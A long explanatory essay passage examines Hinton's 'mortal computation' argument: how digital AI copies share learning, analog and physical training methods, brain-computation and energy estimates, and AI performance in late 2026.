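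5. A machine that learns from examples doesn't have to follow instructions exactly. Engineers could build it from low-power analog parts and let it learn to use the quirks of each part.
6. What it learns then works only on that piece of hardware, and disappears when the hardware fails.

Hinton calls this mortal computation. Brains are an example, since a person's synapses suit that person's own neurons and would be useless in another brain. Ulmann and colleagues report a milder form of the problem in analog AI chips. No two chips respond identically, so engineers have to train a network, or at least adjust it, on the chip that will run it.

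### How copies share what they learn

The copies share what they learn as groups of GPUs do during training. Each calculates its own changes to the same starting weights, and all of them then make the average change:

new weight = old weight + (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) / K

where K is the number of copies and d₁, d₂ and so on are the changes they calculated. If three copies start with a weight of 0.50 and calculate changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.01, all three change it to 0.51.

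Stellar Moments recounts Hinton's analogy of a thousand students who each take a different university course. If they could keep averaging their connection strengths, each would end up knowing the content of all thousand courses.

People could not do this even if they could measure and adjust every synapse, because the synapses of two brains do not correspond. Suppose one small network uses its first unit to detect ears and its second to detect wheels, while another network does the reverse. Both can tell a cat from a car, but averaging their weights produces a network that can't, because each of its units responds equally to ears and wheels.

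*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a physicist's article in OhmyNews, objects that Hinton misleads the public. Chatbots don't usually change their weights while people use them. They seem to learn because the software saves earlier messages and adds them to the input. This is a fair correction, but copies can still share what they learn during training, before the developers release the model. The article also points out that machines may round differently, so copies don't always calculate the same results. But the copies can store identical weights, and small rounding differences matter little in an average.

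In ordinary training, copies constantly calculate opposite changes to the same weight. If the copies have the same weights and equal shares of the data, their average change is the one that a single machine would have calculated from all the data. Conflicts are more serious when copies learn separately for a long time, but some separation does little harm. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues let eight copies of a language model train separately for 500 steps between exchanges. The result was as good as when the copies exchanged changes at every step.

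### Teaching by imitation

A machine can also pass on its knowledge through distillation, in which another machine (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of the first (the teacher). The teacher processes an example, and the student adjusts its weights to make its output more like the teacher's. The student never uses the teacher's weights, so the two can have completely different hardware.

The teacher's outputs can contain more than the right answers. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the example of a network that recognizes a BMW but might also give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, many times more than it gives "carrot". A student can learn from these probabilities that cars resemble trucks more than vegetables. In one experiment, a small network learned to recognize handwritten digits from a larger network's outputs,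 using examples that included no 3s. After the researchers corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test.

Distillation is still slow, because each output shows only how the teacher responds to one example. If the output is one of 1,000 categories, the student receives at most about ten bits of information. A full list of probabilities can contain more, but the student needs many examples to learn how the teacher responds in general.

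People have even less to imitate. According to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton thinks listeners learn by trying to predict a speaker's words. They hear the words the speaker chose, but not the probabilities the speaker's brain gave to all the others.

### How much more can digital copies share?

Hinton estimates that a sentence contains about 100 bits of information, according to TeamDay. A trillion 16-bit weights take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, as much as 160 billion sentences. Someone saying one sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need about 25,000 years to say that many.

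Hinton's figures for the advantage vary widely. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's 2025 Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture, he wrote that digital systems are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information", while Stellar Moments quotes him as saying billions.

Such comparisons overstate the difference in useful knowledge. Suppose a copy reads 1,000 sentences, or about 100,000 bits, and calculates a change to each of its trillion weights. The list of changes is 160 million times as long as the text, but everything it contains about the world was already in the text or the old weights. The copy could send the 1,000 sentences instead, and every other copy could calculate the same changes from them. Sharing weight changes mainly saves the other copies from processing the text themselves. With 1,000 copies, each has to process only a thousandth of the total text.

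Many of the transmitted bits are also unnecessary. In *Deep Gradient Compression* (2017), Yujun Lin and colleagues cut the data that machines exchanged during training by a factor of 270 to 600 without losing accuracy. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a trillion weights can hold about 2 × 10¹² bits of such knowledge, an eighth of the raw total.

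A sentence can be more useful than its 100 bits suggest because it builds on what the listener already knows. For example, "The bridge is closed" is enough to make a driver plan a different route. But even 2 × 10¹² bits correspond to 20 billion sentences, far more than anyone could say in a lifetime, so digital copies still have a very large advantage.

### Why backpropagation needs an accurate model

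Hinton also argues that digital machines have a better way to learn, backpropagation. This standard method sends error signals backwards through a network. It calculates each weight's effect on the output from how the later layers respond to changes in their input.

Take a network with one input x and two weights in a row:

y = w₂ × w₁ × x

Raising w₁ by a small amount d changes the output by w₂ × x × d. Suppose x is 1, the output is too high, and the engineer believes w₂ is 0.05. Backpropagation will then lower w₁ to reduce the output. But if a flaw in an analog chip makes w₂ equal to −0.05 instead, lowering w₁ raises the output and increases the error.

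In a deep network, the calculation multiplies together one such factor for every layer. If each factor is 10 per cent too large, the result after 30 layers is about 17 times the correct value. A digital machine avoids this problem because it has the exact weights and intermediate results it used.

An engineer could train the network without a model by changing each weight slightly and measuring whether the error falls. But *Unifying Physical Backpropagation* (Bösch, Gediz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of measurements grows with the number of weights. A network with a trillion weights would need about a trillion runs for a single training step, while backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass.

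### Learning on imprecise hardware

One solution is physics-aware training, introduced in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021), in which the real device calculates the output and a digital model of the device handles only the backward pass. The backward pass therefore starts from the device's real error, not a faulty model's prediction of it. The method still needs a reasonably good model and constant communication between the device and a digital computer.

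Some devices can do the backward pass themselves. Engineers run the device a second time with error signals as its input, then compare the two runs. Bösch and colleagues show that this gives exact results in linear systems, where doubling the input doubles the response, if a signal from point A to point B has the same effect as one from B to A. Networks of ordinary resistors have this property.

Nonlinear systems whose signals change over time must also be able to run in reverse, which friction and similar losses generally prevent. Equilibrium propagation avoids this problem by comparing two stable states of the same circuit.

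Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) tested the method on a much larger problem than before in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. Their ten-layer network learned to sort full-size photographs into categories. The correct category was missing from its five best guesses for 13.23 per cent of test pictures, compared with 12.2 per cent when trained with backpropagation. But they simulated the network on GPUs, and it is unclear whether anyone could build this kind of network efficiently in analog hardware. Demonstrations on real devices have been very small.

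Other methods train a network without calculating exactly how each weight affects the output. In 2022, Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which shows a network real and false examples. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the false ones, so no error signal travels backwards. Hinton found it somewhat slower than backpropagation and slightly less accurate on several small problems. *Backpropagation-free Training of Deep Physical Neural Networks* (2023) adapted the idea to networks made of physical devices.

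Another approach sends the final error directly to every layer through a fixed set of random connections. The layers gradually adapt until these random signals become useful. In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024), Wang, Müller and colleagues used light scattered by a cloudy material to make the random connections, and trained a language model with 1.07 billion weights. About 330 million of these received the optical signals directly. The model itself ran on digital hardware. Training took about 20 hours, compared with two for backpropagation. The model's text was poor, largely because its context was only 24 tokens long. On a climate prediction task, the same method was about as accurate as backpropagation.

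Analog arrays can also do most of the multiplications if digital circuits calculate the weight changes. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the weight changes need more precision. If one example calls for a change of +10.0 and another for −9.9, the total is only 0.1, so a 1 per cent error in either number can be about as large as the total.

Wu and colleagues simulated this arrangement for language models with up to 123 million weights, whereas most earlier studies of analog training had used a few million at most. Making the model ten times larger reduced its error measure by about 41 per cent with analog training and 42 per cent with digital training, but the analog models remained less accurate.

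AI systems can now help train such hardware. *In Situ Training of Optical Neural Networks by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that trained an optical network using only measurements from the device. The agent planned the measurements and tuned the patterns that steer the light. The network performed about as well as one trained by backpropagation through a carefully calibrated model.

### Must analog knowledge die with the machine?

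Many analog networks can outlast their hardware, so they are not mortal in Hinton's sense. IBM's analog chips, for example, run networks that were trained digitally, so engineers can program the same weights into a replacement if a chip fails.

Copying is harder when a network has learned on the analog chip itself, but this may be a solvable engineering problem. Engineers can measure the weights directly if the chip has wires for reading its cells. Otherwise, they may be able to calculate the weights from the chip's outputs. In a layer that only multiplies and adds, setting one input to 1 and all the others to 0 makes the outputs equal to that input's weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs therefore needs 1,000 such measurements, plus repeats to average out the noise.

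Engineers could also record the signals between groups of layers and train each group in a second machine to reproduce them. This is still distillation, but the signals give the second machine much more information than the final answers do. If the second machine is digital, engineers can then copy what it learned to other digital machines without further distillation.

Training can also make a network depend less on the quirks of one chip. *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (2022) proposes training a network once on a model of a very faulty optical chip, so that it works on all less faulty chips without retraining. *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (2024) favours weights that still work after small disturbances, and reports reliable transfer between devices. *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for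 Transfer Learning* (2025) found in simulations that errors in transferring weights had a negligible effect below a level that depended on the task and the model.

These methods give up some of the savings Hinton had in mind. Wires for reading every cell take up space, and a network that works on any chip cannot take full advantage of the quirks of a particular chip. Designers of analog machines can therefore avoid mortality by accepting smaller savings, whereas nobody can yet read out the synapses of a living human brain.

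### How Hinton changed his mind

Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in his 2022 paper on the forward-forward algorithm and presented the idea as a way to run large networks on very little power. He had long expected AI to improve by becoming more like the brain. In a June 2026 interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he described realizing that digital systems have something "much better than our brains", the ability of many copies to learn together.

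Hinton also cited the size of chatbots as support. In an interview with Scott Pelley, quoted in Digital Scholarship, he said that the largest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain, yet knew far more. He concluded that they probably had a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

Language models may know more than people mainly because they read more, rather than because they learn better. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Someone who hears 30,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 220 million words, tens of thousands of times fewer. People need far fewer words to learn a language, so the brain may learn more from each example, while backpropagation may be better at storing knowledge in a limited number of weights.

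Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, has doubted both Hinton's argument from parallel copies and his argument from backpropagation. One reason for caution about the copies is that adding more of them brings diminishing returns. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that the number of training steps roughly follows

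steps = S × (1 + C / B)

where B is the number of examples that all the copies process per step, S is the smallest possible number of steps, and C depends on the task. If B equals C, training takes 2S steps. With ten times as many copies it takes 1.1S, so it is less than twice as fast.

An electronic analog machine might also need fewer copies than Hinton's comparison with people suggests. Circuits can respond thousands or millions of times faster than neurons, so one machine could process far more text than a person can read in a lifetime. It would still learn more slowly than a large group of equally fast machines that shared their weight changes.

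Hinton claims only that backpropagation scales much better than any learning method yet found for analog hardware, so a better analog method could still be found. Kerjan and colleagues came within about one percentage point of backpropagation in simulation, and they suspect that the main obstacle to scaling equilibrium propagation is the physical networks rather than the learning method.

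## Do hardware differences stand in the way of human-level machine intelligence?

Digital machines can share what they learn far more easily than brains can, but they may still fall short of people in other ways. Ray separated three achievements that people often confuse when they discuss whether machines will catch up:

- computing power equal to a human's, or enough operations per second
- performance equal to a human's, or doing tasks as well as people do
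- computing like a human, or having the same kind of intelligence

Human-level machine intelligence means performing as well as a human. A machine needs enough computing power to do that, but it may not have to compute the way a human brain does.

Ray argued that each material favours its own form of intelligence, so a digital mind would probably be as different from a human one as chips are from cells. He imagined asking silicon-brained robots that had never seen carbon-based life whether they could build a computer from a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen, water and dissolved minerals. Their engineers might propose tiny molecular switches, but would never think of neurons.

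The hardware arguments concern different items on this list:

| Argument | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Digital parts fail | Computing power, because redundancy and repeated work use some of it up |
| Large programs break | Performance |
| AI systems make strange mistakes | Performance |
| Separate states lose something continuous | Performance if thinking needs the lost detail, otherwise only computing like a human |
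| Digital chips use too much energy | The cost of computing power |
| Thought depends on living material | Computing like a human |

### The argument from living material

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) asks what machines people could actually build, rather than what machines can compute in principle. A mechanical computer of the kind Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century could in principle run Microsoft Word, but in practice nobody could make one big and fast enough.

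Chirimuuta, a philosopher, calls a system practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

1. Some formal description of the system can run in a fundamentally different material, with resources that people could reasonably obtain.
2. That description is rich enough to account for everything that researchers have observed the system do.

Morse code meets both conditions. A message can consist of flashes, sounds or marks on paper, because only the difference between short and long matters. Digital computers also meet them, since engineers design the circuits so that only two ranges of voltage count. Chirimuuta argues in four steps that the brain does not:

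1. Brains are expensive. The human brain takes about 20 per cent of the energy the body uses at rest, so evolution favoured nervous systems that signal cheaply.
2. The cheapest way to signal is to use what the material already does. An arm that is either up or down conveys one bit. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, the same arm conveys four bits, but this code depends on how arms move and is hard to transfer to a candle.
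3. A system that can run in many materials has to ignore most properties of its own. It must also spend resources to stop those properties from interfering, as computers do when they run cooling fans.
4. Evolution could not afford such waste. The brain must therefore use many properties of living cells, and a description that leaves them out will not capture everything the brain does.

A description of the brain could include its cells' chemistry, but a digital computer would then have to simulate vast numbers of molecular interactions. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like AI is not feasible on digital hardware, and that the only feasible route is probably synthetic biology, the engineering of living cells.

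The premise about resource use is plausible. Sarpeshkar, whom Chirimuuta cites, also found that analog signals need fewer resources at low precision. But the conclusion applies only to human-like AI, by which Chirimuuta means a machine that has all human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's own methods. Chirimuuta allows that neural networks may already have an "alien" form of intelligence. So even if the argument is correct, a machine could match human performance without computing as a human does.

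It also gives little reason to favor analog chips. Silicon differs from living cells whether or not its voltages are continuous, and Chirimuuta points out that brain-inspired chips leave out chemical signals, as ordinary neural networks do. The paper leaves open whether some future analog or quantum computer could do better.

Even if the brain uses a property of its cells, a machine may not need that property. A neuron might need a complicated chemical reaction for something a chip can do with a few additions. Evolution had only cells to work with, so its solutions don't show what is easy to do in silicon. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model can omit, and cites a study in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one.

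The argument also lacks an estimate of how much computation a model of the brain's chemical and electrical signals would take. Chirimuuta writes that researchers still have to make one. This matters because a model that needed ten times the computation of today's networks would be expensive but feasible, while one that needed a trillion times as much would not be.

### How much computation would match a brain?

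Researchers usually measure computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a single step such as an addition or multiplication. Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain is a rough conversion.

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and compared several methods of estimating the answer, one of which is to count signals. If 10¹⁴ synapses each receive one spike a second, and a computer needs ten operations to reproduce the effect of each spike, it needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith found estimates of this kind between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

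Another method starts with the computation used by an artificial system that does roughly the work of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this method less weight, because the retina may not be typical and nobody knows exactly what larger parts, such as the visual cortex, do.

According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, that is also the upper limit on the brain's operations per second. Carlsmith did not consider this reasoning conclusive, but he thought there was a less than 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s to match the brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right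 software.

Several later estimates start from Carlsmith's figure. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises it about thirtyfold because brains are so efficient, and allows for being off by a factor of 100 in either direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and uses the brain as a deliberately rough comparison.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher estimates, 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by one method and 6.2 × 10¹⁸ by another. The first method multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and by a maximum firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Neurons in the cortex fire up to about ten times a second, and using that rate would lower the first estimate by a factor of at least 100.

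The range is far wider if a computer has to reproduce the brain's mechanisms in detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2008 roadmap that estimated 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. A simple model neuron, which adds up its input and fires at a threshold, takes 4 to 40 operations to simulate a millisecond of brain activity. A model that tracks the channels in the neuron's membrane takes hundreds or more than a thousand. Simulations of individual atoms rarely cover more than a few millionths of a second. Nobody knows which details matter, so Chirimuuta's claim about chemistry could be right, or it could be wrong by many powers of ten.

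Existing computers easily reach the lower estimates. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the first 100,000 chips in xAI's Colossus cluster can in theory do more than 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second, or about 10¹⁵ each. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one of these chips is as fast as a brain.

A single GPU has far too little memory to store the strengths of all the brain's synapses. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses take 100 terabytes, which would fill about 350 of the largest GPUs of 2025, with 288 gigabytes each. Moving data is also a problem. Over the past two decades, peak processing speed has grown by a factor of 3 every two years, compared with 1.6 for the speed of memory and 1.4 for the speed of links between chips.

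Carlsmith's figures are amounts of computing power that would probably be enough. The minimum could be lower, because the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's. By most of these estimates, computing power has already reached the human level, as Ray expected.

### Simulations the size of a brain

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has. It ran on 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Brain scans determined how many neurons each small region had and how strongly the regions connected. The program chose the individual connections and their strengths at random within those limits.

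Storing every synapse takes a great deal of memory. The program can instead recreate a neuron's connections each time the neuron fires, using a random-number generator that starts from the same seed and so always produces the same connections. This works only because the connections never change, so the simulated brain cannot learn. It also contains nothing that a person has learned, so it cannot answer questions, though Feng and colleagues used it to compare firing patterns in epilepsy with normal ones.

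The supercomputer sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the theoretical maximum for those nodes. Much of the difficulty is in moving data. The simulation's messages averaged 357 bytes, while network links typically approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes.

Smaller simulations can use more realistic neurons. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 model of a mouse's whole cortex that had 9 million detailed neurons and ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Speed is another constraint. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated about 4 million simple neurons from a monkey's visual areas on 32 GPUs. Each second of brain activity took about 15 seconds to simulate.

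Golosio and colleagues estimate that the European supercomputer JUPITER could run a network the size of the human cortex. But Thomas Nowotny, a researcher at the University of Sussex, said in an interview that even with simulations as large as a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain" (quoted by Tangermann in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*).

The main reason is a lack of data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has simultaneously recorded individual spikes from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes one for a male fruit fly, which contains over 166,000 neurons. In the largest human sample, about a cubic millimetre of cortex, researchers had fully checked only 104 neurons.

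Brain mapping is getting much cheaper. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that human checking of a mouse brain map would alone cost $7 billion to $21 billion. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a complete map could now be made in about five years for $100 million, and the first human brain will probably be on a computer within the next few decades.

Digital models based on maps of the fly's brain have predicted how its neurons respond during behaviours such as feeding and grooming. This suggests that a model can leave out much of the chemistry and still explain some behaviour, although a fly's feeding is much simpler than human reasoning. Copying a human brain would require the same missing data whether the copy was analog or digital.

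### The energy of a brain and of an AI system

A brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 30 years, it uses

20 watts × 24 hours × 365 days × 30 years ≈ 5,300 kilowatt-hours

Training a large language model takes thousands of times as much energy as a brain uses in 30 years. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 (2024) lists about 31 million hours of GPU time for the largest version, on chips that can draw 700 watts each. At full power, the GPUs alone would use about 22 million kilowatt-hours, or 4,100 times as much as the brain. Running 100,000 such chips at full power for 100 days would use 168 million kilowatt-hours, or 32,000 times as much.

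An AI model can use less energy than a person to produce a single answer. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, so a person who needs several minutes to write the same answer uses more energy. Long tasks, in which a model reasons for hours or many copies work together, use far more energy than a typical prompt.

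Comparing training with a human lifetime is uneven, partly because evolution has already shaped the structure of a baby's brain. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) summarizes estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of the computation needed to train a human-level machine. They range from about 10²⁴ operations, based on one human lifetime, to about 10⁵⁰, based on the evolution of all animals. The lifetime figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years). Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3 model, about 40 times the lifetime figure but a minute fraction of the evolutionary one.

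Many people can also use the same trained model, whereas every human brain has to learn for itself. If 100 million people use a model that took 22 million kilowatt-hours to train, each person's share is 0.22 kilowatt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 11 hours.

The same problem affects comparisons of power use. Chirimuuta quotes a passage that contrasts a 17-watt brain with a 2-megawatt computing cluster and puts the difference at up to six orders of magnitude. The two figures differ by a factor of about 118,000, or five orders of magnitude, and a cluster can serve thousands of people at once.

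Machines also train on far more text than people read. Reading the roughly 11 trillion words in Llama 3's training data at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take a person about 86,000 years, and their brain would use 15 million kilowatt-hours. The GPUs that trained the model used 22 million, only about 1.5 times as much energy per word. The brain uses less energy to learn a language mainly because people need so few words to learn one.

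The energy bill has not stopped developers from training large models. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 22 million kilowatt-hours cost $2.2 million, a small part of the total cost of a large training run. Cheaper analog multiplication could let more people use these models, or let developers train larger ones for the same money.

### What digital systems do in late 2026

Ray was not confident that performance would follow computing power. Results from the autumn of 2026 show how far it has followed.

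On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an open problem since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem concerns two ways to combine the numbers in a square table. If the rows are (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Efficient shortcuts exist for computing the determinant of a large table. The proofs show that the permanent has none, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

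Both proofs have versions written for the proof checker Lean. Critics expected digital machines to fail at long chains of steps in which one mistake can ruin the result, and a proof is such a chain. Because digital symbols are exact, a program can check every step.

In physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, and the model got 49 of the final answers right. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers first marked several of the model's answers wrong, but those answers were right, and the model had found errors in the human solutions.

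Each calculation cost less than $3 on average. If a tenth of that went to electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a calculation used up to about 3 kilowatt-hours. An expert's brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day, and the whole body about 0.8. The machine may have used several times as much energy as the expert, but the calculation cost far less than the expert's salary for a day.

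Diagnosis requires choosing questions and tests as well as calculating. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. On very hard cases, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent. The study does not cover the whole job, since a real doctor can also examine the patient and ask a specialist.

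Forecasting tests judgement about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have memorized the answers. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports that ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the gap was 20 points. AI systems closed it in little more than a year while still running on digital hardware.

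### Does digital hardware explain the remaining gaps?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Training is a likely explanation. A program can check millions of attempted calculations and reward the correct ones, but nobody can quickly score a million business strategies, because it may take years to find out whether a strategy worked, and experts may still disagree about why. The same chips run the model on both kinds of task, so digital hardware does not explain the gap between them.

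Neural networks are also weak at continued learning, because learning something new changes weights that also store older knowledge. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. As it learned the new sums, it quickly lost the old ones.

Analog weights would have the same problem, because new changes would overwrite their old values too. Software can reduce it on digital chips, for example by mixing old examples with the new ones. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), James Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead made it harder to change the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Their network could then learn several video games in sequence and still play the earlier ones. People still learn more flexibly from a few experiences, but these results suggest looking for improvements in the learning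 method.

Robots remain clumsier than people at many everyday tasks, such as tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, but a different kind of computer chip would not give them the training data or touch sensors they lack. Language models can learn from trillions of words that people have already written, but no comparable record exists of the forces and movements needed to handle objects. Robots also need better bodies, since a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and few artificial hands come close.

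Energy use is a more direct hardware limit for robots, because a robot has to carry its own supply. If the motors used no power, a 2-kilowatt-hour battery could run a 700-watt GPU for less than three hours, or a 20-watt processor for 100 hours. Analog chips might therefore let a robot run its AI for longer between charges. Designers who use digital chips can also save energy by using a smaller model or having the robot send hard problems to a data center. Sending them adds a delay, which may be too long for catching a falling glass but hardly matters for planning how to clear a table.
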